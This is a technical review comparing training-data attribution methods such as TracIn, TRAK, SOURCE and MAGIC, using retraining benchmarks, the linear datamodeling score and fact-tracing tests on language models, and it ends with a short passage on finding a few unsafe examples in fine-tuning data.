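Heidari and colleagues found a similar loss in retraining experiments. They trained small transformers on chains of arithmetic steps, using eight data groups that partly repeated and partly complemented one another. They fitted several models to predict the result of training on any subset. One that allows for interactions between groups reached a rank correlation of 0.74 on unseen subsets, but the correlation fell to 0.39 when the researchers replaced its predictions with sums of its Shapley values. None of the eight models they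 compared exceeded about 0.40 with sums, so an LDS of 0.4 may be close to the best that a method with one score per group can achieve on such a task.

Heidari and colleagues designed this task to have strong interactions. Adding up individual effects often works better on ordinary data. MAGIC does this and reached a correlation of 0.96, though with only a random 1% of the data removed. *DeGLIF for Label Noise Robust Node Classification using GNNs* (2025) removed random groups of nodes from the training data of graph neural networks, which learn from items linked in a network. The sum of the nodes' influence scores predicted the effect of removing a group almost as well as individual scores predicted the effect of removing single nodes.

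Both of these tests removed examples at random, and a random group rarely contains all the copies of a text or all the sources for a fact. Additivity is more likely to fail when developers delete everything on one topic. The assumption also limits every method that gives each example a fixed score, so it doesn't by itself explain why TracIn might score lower than TRAK.

### Random halves and targeted removals

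Training on random halves handles duplicates better than leave-one-out does. With the two identical examples A and B, about half of the random subsets lack B, so A's average effect is about 0.25, like its Shapley value, instead of the zero that leave-one-out gives. With ten copies, using random halves no longer helps much, because only about one subset in 500 lacks all nine of the others.

A more serious problem is that the LDS gives little weight to the top of the ranking. Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, show that if effects add up, the LDS is approximately the correlation between the estimated and true influence of all training examples:

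LDS ≈ correlation(estimated influence, true influence)

This is because a random subset is just as likely to include an example with a small influence as one with a large influence. Thousands of small influences can then matter more in total than a few large ones.

Suppose that 10 out of 50,000 training examples have an influence of 10 on a query, and the rest have an influence of 1 or −1 in equal numbers. One method gives the ten important examples a score of zero but scores all the others correctly. Its correlation with the true influences is 0.99. A second method scores the ten important examples correctly and gives everything else a score of zero. Its correlation is 0.14, although it is far more useful to someone looking for the main causes of a prediction.

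In practice, which method does best can also depend on the test. On CIFAR-10, with scores averaged over ten models, SOURCE was the best method at finding examples whose removal caused a misclassification, but it didn't have the highest LDS.

*Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) tests influence estimates for logistic regression on a broader set of removals. Some of the removed groups are random, some consist of examples that lie close together, and some come from the top of a ranking. To get several different top-ranked groups of k examples, the researchers remove a random half of the 2k highest-ranked examples each time. Testing all three kinds of group would show whether a method that predicts random removals well also predicts the targeted removals that developers are more likely to carry out. Subset size seems to matter less, because Bae and colleagues found that methods usually ranked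 in the same order across subset sizes, except when only one example was left out.

### Whether TracIn should have to pass

All these tests measure the effect of removing training data. Pruthi and colleagues did not set out to estimate that effect, so a low LDS doesn't show that TracIn's derivation is wrong. K and Søgaard go further and reject leave-one-out as a gold standard for neural networks, because an example's effect depends on the state of the model and on the other training data.

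Like Pruthi and colleagues, they interpret TracInCP as an estimate of how the query's loss would change if the model took one training step on an example, starting from each checkpoint. Researchers could test this directly by taking those steps and measuring the loss. Nguyen and colleagues measured the effect of one additional training step, but only near the end of training. These effects also depended on the initial weights, with an average p-value of 0.25 on the small MNIST set, compared with 0.33 for leave-one-out.

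A one-step test would be fairer to TracIn as its developers defined it, but it wouldn't help someone decide which data to delete. The best test for that depends on the planned deletion. The LDS is informative about dropping a large random part of the data. A developer who plans to delete the 100 highest-scoring documents should instead retrain without them and compare the result with that of retraining without 100 similar documents chosen at random.

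## Retraining results for classifiers and small language models

Park and colleagues introduced the LDS in 2023 and used it to compare TRAK with older methods, including TracIn, which did badly. They trained ResNet-9 networks on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-2, its subset of cats and dogs. They also trained a ResNet-18 on 1,000-class ImageNet and fine-tuned BERT on QNLI. For each task they drew 100 random halves of the training data, trained five models on each half, and averaged the score over 2,000 queries.

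The table gives their results with 95% intervals. "Models" is the number of trained models each method used to calculate its scores, and times are for one A100 GPU.

| Task | Method | Models | Minutes | LDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-2 | TRAK | 5 | 3 | 0.203 ± 0.003 |
| | TracIn | 100 | 100 | 0.056 ± 0.002 |
| | Datamodels | 1,000 | 500 | 0.162 ± 0.005 |
| CIFAR-10 | TRAK | 20 | 20 | 0.271 ± 0.004 |
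| | TracIn | 20 | 60 | 0.056 ± 0.007 |
| | Influence functions | 1 | 20,000 | 0.037 ± 0.013 |
| | Datamodels | 5,000 | 2,500 | 0.199 ± 0.004 |
| QNLI | TRAK | 10 | 640 | 0.416 ± 0.010 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 284 | 0.077 ± 0.029 |
| | Influence functions | 1 | 18,000 | 0.114 ± 0.043 |
| | Datamodels | 20,000 | 176,000 | 0.344 ± 0.032 |
| ImageNet | TRAK | 100 | 2,920 | 0.188 ± 0.006 |
| | TracIn | 1 | 76 | 0.008 ± 0.006 |
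| | Influence functions | 20 | over 100,000 | 0.037 ± 0.006 |
| | Datamodels | 30,000 | 525,000 | 0.145 ± 0.001 |

TracIn's scores were only slightly better than chance. Suppose two models are each trained on a random half of CIFAR-10, and someone uses the scores to guess which model will produce the higher output on a query. If predictions and outputs are roughly normally distributed, an LDS of 0.056 means the guess is right about 52% of the time. TRAK's LDS of 0.271 corresponds to 59%, and its 0.416 on QNLI to 64%. TRAK was also far from accurate, but its LDS was about four to five times TracIn's on the first three tasks, a ratio too large for noise in retraining to explain.

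### Advantages that TRAK had

In two of the four comparisons, TRAK averaged over more models than TracIn, with 100 against one on ImageNet and ten against one on QNLI. Both methods used 20 models on CIFAR-10, and TracIn used 20 times as many as TRAK on CIFAR-2. Even with a single model, TRAK scored 0.096 on CIFAR-2, higher than TracIn with 100.

Giving both methods the same computing time would also favour TRAK. TracIn needs gradients from several checkpoints of each model, so scoring one model on QNLI took 284 minutes, more than four times the roughly 64 minutes TRAK needed.

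TRAK also had less obvious advantages. Park and colleagues used random projection to shorten TracIn's gradients to between 500 and 1,000 numbers, and TRAK's to between 4,000 and 20,000. Projecting to 500 numbers adds a random error of about 0.045 to the cosine between two unrelated gradients, compared with about 0.007 for 20,000. Averaging over 100 models would cut TracIn's error about tenfold if each model had its own projection, so projection error is unlikely to explain the result on CIFAR-2. It could matter more on QNLI and ImageNet, where TracIn used one model.

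On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, TRAK also set most of its scores to zero and shrank the rest. For CIFAR-10, Park and colleagues chose how many scores to keep by checking which number best predicted the outputs of the models they had already trained for TRAK. TracIn had no such step, but TRAK still scored several times higher than TracIn on CIFAR-2 and QNLI, where neither method used it.

Park and colleagues designed TRAK to do well on the LDS and used CIFAR-2 as their main test case while developing it. This is a reason to give more weight to comparisons by other groups, though it doesn't make the scores wrong.

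### Influence functions in 2023

The influence functions in this comparison were not clearly better than TracIn on CIFAR-10 or QNLI, where the two methods' intervals overlap. The intervals for influence functions are wide because Park and colleagues ran this slow calculation for only 50 to 100 queries. Influence functions did better than TracIn on ImageNet, but they used 20 models to TracIn's one and took more than 1,000 times as long.

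These influence functions used only the last layer. When Park and colleagues included more layers, the calculation diverged or ran out of memory. They also restricted TRAK to the last layer, which makes it almost the same as a last-layer influence function. Averaged over 100 models, this version scored 0.120 on CIFAR-10, while TRAK with the full gradient scored 0.413. On QNLI the scores were 0.195 and 0.589. The poor results for influence functions therefore probably came largely from leaving out most of the network and using too few models, so they aren't good evidence that correcting for curvature is useless.

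### TracIn against SOURCE

A year later, Bae and colleagues gave TracIn a fairer test while evaluating SOURCE. They used TracInCP with six checkpoints and full gradients, without random projection. They ran influence functions with EK-FAC, which covered nearly all the layers. They tested each method with one trained model and with ten. The tasks were two regression datasets, MNIST, FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, three text classification tasks with BERT, and language modelling on WikiText-2 with GPT-2. The networks had between 560,000 and 120 million weights.

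With one model, SOURCE had the highest LDS on every task. With ten models, it was highest on every task except CIFAR-10. The table gives the scores for FashionMNIST, where a small fully connected network was trained on about a tenth of the images.

| Method | LDS, one model | LDS, ten models |
|---|---|---|
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| HYDRA, fast version | 0.16 | 0.17 |
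| TracInCP | 0.20 | 0.21 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| SOURCE, averaged weights | 0.42 | 0.48 |
| SOURCE | 0.46 | 0.53 |

TracInCP did much better here than in the 2023 tests. With one model it beat TRAK easily, and with ten it was only slightly behind. It also beat an estimate that scored 0.11, which involved training 512 extra models on random halves of the data and comparing the average output of those trained with and without each example. TRAK's large advantage over TracIn therefore doesn't extend to every network, although SOURCE scored more than twice as high as TracInCP.

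The two columns also suggest that TRAK and TracInCP go wrong for different reasons. Using ten models instead of one roughly tripled TRAK's score. Averaging ten independent sets of scores can multiply a correlation by at most √10, or about 3.2, so almost all the variation in TRAK's single-model predictions must have been noise. TRAK's ten models were also trained on random halves of the data, which may have helped slightly. Vary and colleagues found the same noise on CIFAR-10, where they needed five models to forecast how averaging would improve TRAK, but only two for other methods.

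TracInCP barely improved with ten models, so its errors are mostly systematic and more averaging won't remove them.

Bae and colleagues also tested removing top-ranked proponents on FashionMNIST, CIFAR-10, rotated MNIST digits, and a BERT task of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Removing SOURCE's top choices caused more misclassifications than removing those of TracIn or the other methods. In these tests, TracIn's list of top proponents was worse than SOURCE's. Its low LDS alone did not establish this, because the LDS gives little weight to the top of the ranking.

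### Short training runs

Bae and colleagues also tested the methods on networks trained for only three epochs. They corrupted 30% of the labels in FashionMNIST and 30% of the target values in the concrete dataset, and kept training short so that the networks wouldn't fit these errors. They gave TracIn and SOURCE a checkpoint from every epoch. On both datasets, TracIn had a higher LDS than influence functions with EK-FAC, although influence functions had done better in the longer runs. SOURCE still had the highest LDS.

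The training settings suggest an explanation. The short FashionMNIST run took about 280 steps at a learning rate of 0.01, which momentum effectively raises to 0.1. The effective learning rate times the number of steps is therefore about 28, compared with about 560 in the ordinary 20-epoch run. The table uses the build-up formula from SOURCE to show how this difference affects an example's total push in a steep direction and a flat one. The two curvatures are illustrative.

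| Run and direction | Correct multiplier | TracIn | Influence function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 epochs, curvature 1 | 1 | 28 | 1 |
| 3 epochs, curvature 0.001 | 28 | 28 | 1,000 |
| 20 epochs, curvature 1 | 1 | 560 | 1 |
| 20 epochs, curvature 0.001 | 430 | 560 | 1,000 |

After three epochs, the influence function overestimates influence in the flat direction by a factor of 36, while TracIn is accurate there. After 20 epochs, the influence function overestimates it by a factor of only 2.3, but TracIn's error in the steep direction has grown from 28-fold to 560-fold. Which method does better depends on how many directions of each kind the network has and how much they matter for the query.

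Damping would normally limit the influence function's error in flat directions, but Bae and colleagues set it to 0.00000001, which has almost no effect. Their own rule would have set it to about 0.035 for the short run, making the multiplier in the flat direction about 28 instead of 1,000. So TracIn did beat influence functions as people often run them, but this exception is weaker evidence against correcting for curvature. SOURCE also corrects for curvature, and it did best because it accounts for the length of the run as well.

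Tests on linear models support this explanation. Bae and colleagues trained a linear regression on the concrete data and a logistic regression on a diabetes dataset, each for three epochs. SOURCE with a single segment beat both TracIn and influence functions. When they trained the models for more epochs, SOURCE's lead over influence functions shrank.

TracIn may therefore be a reasonable choice for a brief fine-tuning run, especially for someone who can't tune the damping. But a run with few epochs isn't necessarily brief. A single pass over a very large dataset can involve hundreds of thousands of steps, which is long enough for pushes in steep directions to fade.

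### Other benchmarks

Deng and colleagues, who hadn't developed any of the methods they compared, also measured the LDS in their 2024 *dattri* benchmark. With logistic regression on MNIST, every method had a positive LDS, and most versions of influence functions scored highest. TRAK matched them when averaged over ten or more models. With a small neural network, also on MNIST, most scores dropped sharply. TRAK averaged over 50 models scored highest, while TracInCP, Grad-Dot and Grad-Cos stayed somewhat above chance.

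They then tested three larger networks, with 5 to 13 million weights: a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-2, a model that composes piano music, and a small language model trained on Shakespeare. Influence functions took too much computation to run. Of the remaining methods, only averaged TRAK had an LDS clearly above zero.

This agrees with the 2023 results, but the test may not have been sensitive enough to detect a weak signal. Deng and colleagues measured the LDS with 50 models, each trained on a different random half of the training data, so they didn't average over seeds. If the noise was similar to that in the CIFAR-10 models that Vary and colleagues studied, TracIn's earlier score of 0.056 would have fallen to about 0.035, which is hard to distinguish from zero with 50 subsets.

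TracInCP was good at finding wrong labels on MNIST, but with a ResNet-9 trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, only TRAK found them better than chance. Pruthi and colleagues had reported a much better CIFAR-10 result for TracInCP, which may be because they trained on all 50,000 images and used checkpoints spread over a long run.

Zheng and colleagues' 2023 results for diffusion models follow the same pattern, although TracInCP came much closer to TRAK for Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on paintings than for models trained on CIFAR-10. Fine-tuning may be easier for TracInCP for the reasons given above, but this is only a guess because the two tasks also differ in their data and models.

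### Differentiating through the whole training run

The methods discussed so far approximate how later training changes an example's effect. In 2025, *MAGIC* showed how to calculate this effect almost exactly for networks of practical size. The method starts from the query's gradient at the end of training and works backwards, one step at a time. For plain gradient descent with one example per step, it keeps a vector v that begins as

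v_T = ∇ℓ(w_T, q)

At each step t, the estimated effect of removing that step's example z is

ηₜ vₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓ(wₜ, z)

The method then updates the vector before moving to the previous step:

vₜ = (I − ηₜHₜ) vₜ₊₁

This gives the same result as the earlier formula without explicitly building the product over later steps. TracIn's formula differs only in using the query's gradient at step t, ∇ℓ(wₜ, q), instead of vₜ₊₁. In the two-weight example, v starts as (1, 1) and is about (0.000002, 0.91) 19 steps back, where TracIn would still use (1, 1). For models trained with Adam, the backward calculation also covers the optimiser's running averages.

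Storing the weights from every step would take far too much memory. As *MathaMAGICal* (2026) explains, the procedure saves a few states and recomputes the others as needed, so its memory use grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps.

The tests covered ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, GPT-2 on Wikipedia text, and Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, fine-tuned on instruction data. For Gemma-2B, the researchers removed random 1% subsets of the data, retrained with the same seed, and measured the loss on MMLU questions. MAGIC's LDS was 0.97, while TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC's predictions were also about the right size, which the LDS doesn't measure. The other two methods' predictions were off by orders of magnitude.

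MAGIC's accuracy falls as more data is removed, because its calculation is still a first-order approximation around the full training set. The LDS was noticeably lower with 20% removed than with 1%. The fixed seed makes this a harder test for TRAK, which estimates the average behavior of models trained with different seeds. MAGIC can estimate this average too, but only by repeating the calculation for several seeds.

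MAGIC also has practical limits, since each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. A single CIFAR-10 query takes about 15 minutes, and TRAK and EK-FAC take 20 to 100 times as long. But for 1,000 queries, MAGIC would need the equivalent of 3,000 to 5,000 training runs, while the other methods would need hardly more computation than for one. MAGIC is well suited to considering many removals for one query because, as Chen and colleagues point out, it yields predictions for every possible subset at once.

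Training also has to be smooth, meaning that a small change in an example's weight must not change the derivative erratically. Many standard training procedures aren't smooth. One workaround is to start the calculation after a few hundred training steps, but then it can't account for the effect of data used earlier.

### The size of the gap in 2026

TracIn's published scores for these classifiers on random halves of the data range from almost zero to about 0.2. The best scores for TRAK and SOURCE are between 0.4 and 0.6 on the smaller tasks.

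| Task | TracIn | Higher-scoring method | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0.21 | 0.53 (SOURCE, 10 models) | 2.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.056 | 0.413 (TRAK, 100 models) | 7 |
| QNLI | 0.077 | 0.589 (TRAK, 100 models) | 8 |
| CIFAR-2 | 0.056 | 0.516 (TRAK, 100 models) | 9 |

TracIn used fewer models than TRAK on CIFAR-10 and QNLI, so those two ratios may be somewhat too high. The CIFAR-2 ratio doesn't have this problem, because both methods used 100 models there.

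MAGIC can predict the effect of small random removals from a single run almost perfectly. TracIn wasn't included in that comparison, so the gap between the two methods is unknown. It is probably large, because TRAK and influence functions with EK-FAC scored below 0.4 in the same comparison, and both usually beat TracIn in other tests.

The ranking of methods is less settled for language models. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) compares document-level attribution methods in five cases and gives average results of 0.05 for TracIn, 0.06 for EK-FAC, 0.03 for SOURCE and 0.00 for TRAK. A version of TracIn that uses cosines, and so divides by gradient length, averaged 0.15. Plain TracIn was close to EK-FAC and SOURCE, which correct for curvature, so dividing by gradient length changed the result more than correcting for curvature did. The LDS tests on classifiers and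 diffusion models showed nearly the reverse.

Direct comparisons should now be easier. *Bergson* (Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues, 2026) provides the first open-source versions of MAGIC, SOURCE and TrackStar, a gradient-based method for tracing language models' answers to their pretraining data. Vary and colleagues have published the outputs of their retrained models for CIFAR-10, QNLI and WikiText-2, so other researchers can calculate an LDS on these tasks without retraining models themselves.

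### What separates the methods

Park and colleagues came closest to isolating the cause by removing parts of TRAK one at a time and measuring the LDS on CIFAR-2.

| Version of TRAK | LDS |
|---|---|
| Standard | 0.499 |
| Without the factor 1 − p for each training example | 0.391 |
| Without the correction for correlated gradients | 0.056 |

The last version is almost the same as Grad-Dot averaged over models, because multiplying by 1 − p turns each training example's log-odds gradient into its loss gradient, apart from the sign. It also had the same LDS as TracIn on this task. The correction for correlated gradients therefore accounts for nearly all of TRAK's advantage on CIFAR-2.

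But TRAK scored only 0.096 with one model, so good results require both the correction and averaging. The correction needs averaging probably because inverting the matrix amplifies directions in which the gradients are small, along with the noise in them.

Using several checkpoints doesn't seem to be the problem with TracIn. On CIFAR-10, TRAK scored 0.355 with the final checkpoints of 100 separate models and 0.350 with 100 checkpoints from ten training runs. But early checkpoints were less useful. Averaged over 100 models, TRAK scored 0.100 when training stopped after one epoch and 0.308 when it stopped after 25. This is evidence against TracInCP's weighting, which often favours early checkpoints.

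On FashionMNIST with ten models, TracInCP scored 0.21, influence functions with EK-FAC scored 0.45, and SOURCE, which also accounts for later training, scored 0.53. Most of the gain over TracInCP was therefore possible with curvature from the final checkpoint alone. With a single model, SOURCE improved more on influence functions, from 0.30 to 0.46, perhaps partly because averaging over several checkpoints reduced the noise.

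## Tracing facts and planted behaviour in language models

When a language model gives a surprising answer, developers usually want a short list of documents to inspect, not a prediction about random halves of the training data. They may want documents that state the answer or documents whose removal would change it. Park and colleagues call the first task fact tracing and the second behaviour tracing. The two can give different lists. For example, a model might work out which country has the largest pyramid from one document that places the pyramid in Giza and another that places Giza in Egypt. Neither document states the answer, so a search for supporting text could miss both, but removing either might change the answer.

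### Gradients against word overlap

In *Towards Tracing Factual Knowledge in Language Models Back to the Training Data*, Akyürek, Bolukbasi and colleagues (2022) reported the first quantitative test of fact tracing. They fine-tuned mT5-base, a language model from 2020, on about 1.6 million examples made from Wikipedia sentences. Each example had a name hidden, and the model learned to fill it in. The dataset, called FTRACE-TREx, also includes queries that each state one fact with a name missing. Annotations list the training examples that express the same fact as each query, an average of 83 per query.

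The main measure was the mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the rank of the first supporting document, averaged over queries. It is 1 if a supporting document always ranks first and 0.5 if the first one is always in second place. To save computation, each method ranked only a set of candidates: all the supporting documents, the top 100 from BM25, 100 with the same answer as the query and 100 chosen at random.

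On facts the model learned during fine-tuning, BM25 scored 0.78 and TracIn 0.49. This version of TracIn had already been improved by using cosines instead of dot products, rescaling gradients as the optimiser does, and choosing the layers that worked best. Its score rose to 0.62 with checkpoints from pretraining, even though the model got these facts wrong before fine-tuning. TracIn therefore seems to have found similar texts more than it traced how the model learned each fact.

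The small candidate sets made the task easier for TracIn, so BM25 would also have won on the full training set. But the dataset favoured BM25, because queries and supporting sentences often shared names and the model's pretraining data included Wikipedia. If a model already predicts a fact fairly well, fine-tuning on it produces only small gradients, and TracIn relies on those gradients.

Akyürek and colleagues therefore made a second dataset with 5,000 invented entities, each with several names, such as "4-entity" and "entity-IV". TracIn scored a perfect 1.00 on it, and BM25 scored 0.88. Of TracIn's top ten examples, 99.5% supported the fact, compared with 52% of BM25's. TracIn's score is an upper limit, because the candidate sets left out most of the 3.2 million training examples. Still, the result shows that gradients can identify the source of a new fact when matching words is unreliable.

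BM25 and TracIn both depend on surface features. *FASTTRACK* (2024) found that BM25 did much worse on paraphrased FTRACE-TREx queries than on the originals. TracIn tended to retrieve sentences with the same hidden word as the query and missed supporting examples that were worded differently.

*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025), a later benchmark, reduced the overlap in words by replacing names in the supporting texts with related but wrong ones, such as Google for Microsoft. The model then learned false facts from these texts, which were harder to find by matching words. The table shows the share of supporting texts that each method placed in its top 50.

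| Method | Pythia 1B | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Similarity of hidden states | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |
| Grad-Cos | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.47 | 0.49 | – |

BM25 came last on the two small models, and on the largest it beat only Grad-Dot. Dividing by gradient length mattered most on the largest model, where Grad-Cos found almost three times as many supporting texts as Grad-Dot. BM25 was still good at ranking a supporting text near the top, with a mean reciprocal rank between 0.68 and 0.83.

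So BM25 can rank first or near the bottom depending on how the benchmark's texts are worded. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* notes that BM25 also beat gradient methods in 2025 tests by Chang and colleagues, who introduced TrackStar. These benchmarks differ in training data, queries and tasks, so it is hard to tell why their rankings disagree.

### Removing the supporting documents

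Retrieval scores can't show whether the supporting documents caused the answer. In 2023, Park and colleagues first measured retrieval on FTRACE-TREx with mT5-small, a model with 300 million parameters. The mean reciprocal rank was 0.09 for TracIn, 0.42 for TRAK and 0.77 for BM25. To test causation, they then took 50 queries the model answered correctly, removed the documents a method ranked highest for them, and fine-tuned eight new models.

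Removing the documents TRAK selected lowered accuracy on the 50 queries by 34%, while removing those BM25 selected lowered it by only 10%. Removing every document annotated as stating the facts lowered it by 12%. So although TRAK was worse than BM25 at finding supporting text, it was much better at finding text the model depended on.

Part of each drop was probably noise from retraining. *Elucidating the Design Space* repeated the test and found that models retrained on all the data with new seeds answered only about 86% of such queries correctly. Park and colleagues compared their models with the original one, which answered every query correctly, so retraining noise alone could explain the drops of 10% and 12%.

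A model trained without the annotated documents can still give the same answers. It may combine facts, as with the pyramid, or the annotations may be incomplete. It may also learn a pattern from other examples. Park and colleagues suggest that a sentence calling a person from Bulgaria Bulgarian could teach a model to call someone from Korea Korean. Pretraining is another likely reason, since mT5 had already been trained on Wikipedia and may only have needed training in answering this type of question.

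This test didn't include TracIn, but a similar test in the same paper did. It used CLIP, a model that matches images to captions. Removing the 400 training pairs that TRAK ranked highest lowered the similarity between a target image and its caption by 0.36, and removing the nearest neighbours lowered it by 0.11. Removing the pairs that TracIn ranked highest had no significant effect.

### Invented facts with known sources

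The best way to know where a model learned a fact is to make up the fact and train the model on it. *Elucidating the Design Space* does this in CATT, a benchmark that makes controlled changes to the training documents. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, an open model from 2026, on two kinds of invented knowledge.

In the simpler task, each fact concerns a made-up function that returns the same value for every input. Documents of 109 to 170 words describe the function in different styles, such as a tutorial, a table of results or a set of software tests. The query always uses the wording "The output of f7(67) is", which never appears in the documents. The other task teaches rules for sorting objects. One rule sends a suitcase to the Birch queue if it has a red strap and to the Cedar queue otherwise. The query describes a "valise" with a new combination of properties, so the model has to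 apply the rule.

A third version adds distractors to the function task, one for every real document. Each distractor is a line that copies the query's wording and ends in the same value but concerns another function, such as "The output of g7(23) is v7".

The main experiments used 50 facts, each with up to 50 documents. For a fact with N documents, recall is the share of them that a method ranks in its top N. Random ranking would give a recall of about 0.02, or 0.01 with distractors. TracIn used eight checkpoints. The table averages recall over the different numbers of documents per fact.

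| Method | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| TracIn | 0.21 | 0.05 | 0.06 |
| TracIn with cosines | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Grad-Dot | 0.07 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| TRAK | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| SOURCE | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 0.59 | 0.06 | 0.19 |
| BM25 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

BM25 did so well because every function has a unique name and every rule has its own property words. The gradient methods mostly missed these cues, though they were plainly in the text. With distractors, taking cosines seems to help more than correcting for curvature, but without distractors EK-FAC did much better than both versions of TracIn.

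Increasing the number of documents per fact from one to 50 lowered recall from 0.88 to 0.07 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, but raised it from 0.11 to 0.22 for TracIn. TRAK's drop came partly from its random projection, which shortened gradients to 4,000 numbers. When gradients were shortened to about 127,000 numbers instead, TRAK's recall with 50 documents was 0.51.

However, the number of repetitions changed along with the number of documents. To keep training at about 1,000 steps, the researchers repeated each document 200 times when a fact had one document and four times when it had 50. Memorised documents have small gradients, so the extra repetition could have affected the methods differently.

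Distractors hurt every gradient method. When TracIn compared a supporting document with a distractor for the same query, it ranked the supporting document higher only 42% of the time. Models trained without distractors answered every test question correctly once each fact had at least five documents, while models trained with them averaged between 78% and 99%. Correct answers therefore did not depend on the distractors, even if distractors teach the model how to complete a sentence with the query's wording. Their high scores were misleading both about which documents support the fact and about the effect of removing them.

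### How averaging hides the useful tokens

A document's loss is normally the average over its tokens. Each layer's gradient is a sum of contributions from every position in the text, so the document's score also splits into one term per token:

score(d, q) = (1/T) Σ sₜ(d, q), summed over the T tokens of document d

Here sₜ is the contribution of token t. It isn't the effect of deleting that token, because the model's internal state at each position also reflects the earlier text.

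Suppose a document has 240 tokens. Five of them state the fact and contribute 3 each, while the others contribute 1 or −1 at random. The five useful tokens raise the document's average by 15/240, or about 0.06. But the random contributions also make averages vary between documents, with a standard deviation of about 0.06. About a quarter of irrelevant documents would therefore outrank this one, or roughly 600 out of 2,450.

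Averaging only the ten highest contributions solves the problem in this example. The useful document gets (5 × 3 + 5 × 1)/10 = 2, and an irrelevant one gets 1.

The useful tokens often don't have high contributions, because cross-entropy's factor of 1 − p shrinks the contributions of tokens that the model predicts confidently. A document about f7 may state its value several times, and a trained model will predict most of these mentions well. With cross-entropy, the tokens that gave the function's value were about as common among the ten highest contributions as in the whole text, and sometimes rarer. With negative log-odds gradients, they were 5 to 11 times as common among the top ten as in the whole text.

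Distractors also benefit from being short (about 12 tokens, compared with about 250 for the real documents), because averaging shrinks their useful part much less. The table separates these effects for a version of TracIn that works layer by layer on shortened gradients, so it can score individual tokens. It gives recall on the function task with distractors.

| How the document combines its tokens | Cross-entropy | Negative log-odds |
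|---|---|---|
| Average over all tokens | 0.04 | 0.07 |
| Sum over all tokens | 0.12 | 0.93 |
| Average over the top 10 tokens | 0.14 | 0.99 |

Changing only the loss or only the way tokens were combined helped little, but changing both worked almost perfectly. Summing the negative log-odds terms instead of averaging them gave most of the gain, reaching 0.93 without selecting tokens. Document length was therefore a large part of the distractor problem.

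### How far the repair goes

The combination of negative log-odds and the top ten tokens also helped other methods.

| Method after the repair | Functions | Functions with distractors | Sorting rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layerwise TracIn | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.32 |
| Grad-Dot | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.31 |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Layerwise TRAK | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.06 |
| TrackStar | 0.96 | 0.13 | 0.32 |

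This is strong evidence against the claim that gradient tracing can't find the source of a fact. The gradients contained the information, but the usual way of turning them into a document score hid it. Grad-Dot, which uses only the final model, did as well as TracIn, so saving checkpoints added nothing here. TrackStar recovered less with distractors, perhaps because it scales each document's gradient to length 1 after correcting for correlations, which may again favour short texts.

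The sorting rules remain difficult. TracIn's recall rose from 0.06 to 0.32, but BM25 still found every document. EK-FAC did better than TracIn, which suggests that correcting for curvature matters more when the query and documents are less alike. Also, all the answers in CATT are single tokens, and a user with real data wouldn't know in advance how many tokens to keep.

The repair also changes what the score measures. Training moved the weights along cross-entropy gradients, so a score based on negative log-odds gradients no longer estimates how much each document lowered the query's loss. Testing whether it better predicts the effect of removing documents requires retraining.

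The researchers tested this on FTRACE-TREx with mT5-small. They chose 50 facts, removed 11,522 of the 1.56 million training examples according to each method's rankings, and fine-tuned eight new models. The table gives the drop in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to control models trained on all the data with the same seeds.

| Method | Drop with the usual score | Drop after the repair | Annotated examples removed after the repair |
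|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-Dot | 7 | 23 | 18% |
| Influence functions with EK-FAC | 30 | 46 | 28% |
| TRAK | 8 | 40 | 24% |

The repair changed only the loss for TRAK, because TRAK's projection mixes the tokens together. Changing the loss also produced nearly all the gain for the other two methods. Keeping only the top ten tokens added one or two points, so diluted evidence may be less of a problem in these short texts than in CATT's longer documents.

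Removing all the annotated examples lowered accuracy by only 9 points. BM25's list contained 76% of them, and removing that list lowered accuracy by 15 points. After the repair, all three gradient methods had a larger effect, although they found far fewer of the annotated examples. With a better baseline, this confirms Park and colleagues' main conclusion that finding text which states a fact is a poor test of whether a method can find the text a model depends on.

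Some of the influential examples evidently taught the model how to answer a type of question. After the repair, removing the examples each method selected also lowered accuracy on other facts about the same relations, by 8 points for Grad-Dot, 12 for TRAK and 14 for EK-FAC. Accuracy on the chosen facts fell about three times as much, so the methods found more than just examples that teach a shared answer pattern. Accuracy on facts about other relations hardly changed.

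TRAK's improvement from 8 to 40 points probably overstates what the new loss would add to TRAK at its best. The test used one model, while Park and colleagues averaged over ten and got a drop of 34% with the usual score. The new loss also removes TRAK's factor of 1 − p, which had raised its LDS on CIFAR-2, so it may help people find documents to delete but not improve predictions about random subsets.

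The retraining test didn't include TracIn. Grad-Dot, the closest substitute, had only half the effect of EK-FAC even after the repair. The lack of a curvature correction therefore remains a weakness for removal, although it made no difference to retrieval in CATT's function tasks.

### Harmful examples and their look-alikes

Developers may also want to trace unwanted behaviour to a small number of bad examples. Jiao and colleagues mixed fewer than 100 unsafe examples into 10,000 harmless conversations and scored each method by the area under its precision-recall curve. For Llama 3.2 1B, Grad-Dot scored 0.55, Grad-Cos 0.69 and LESS 0.70.

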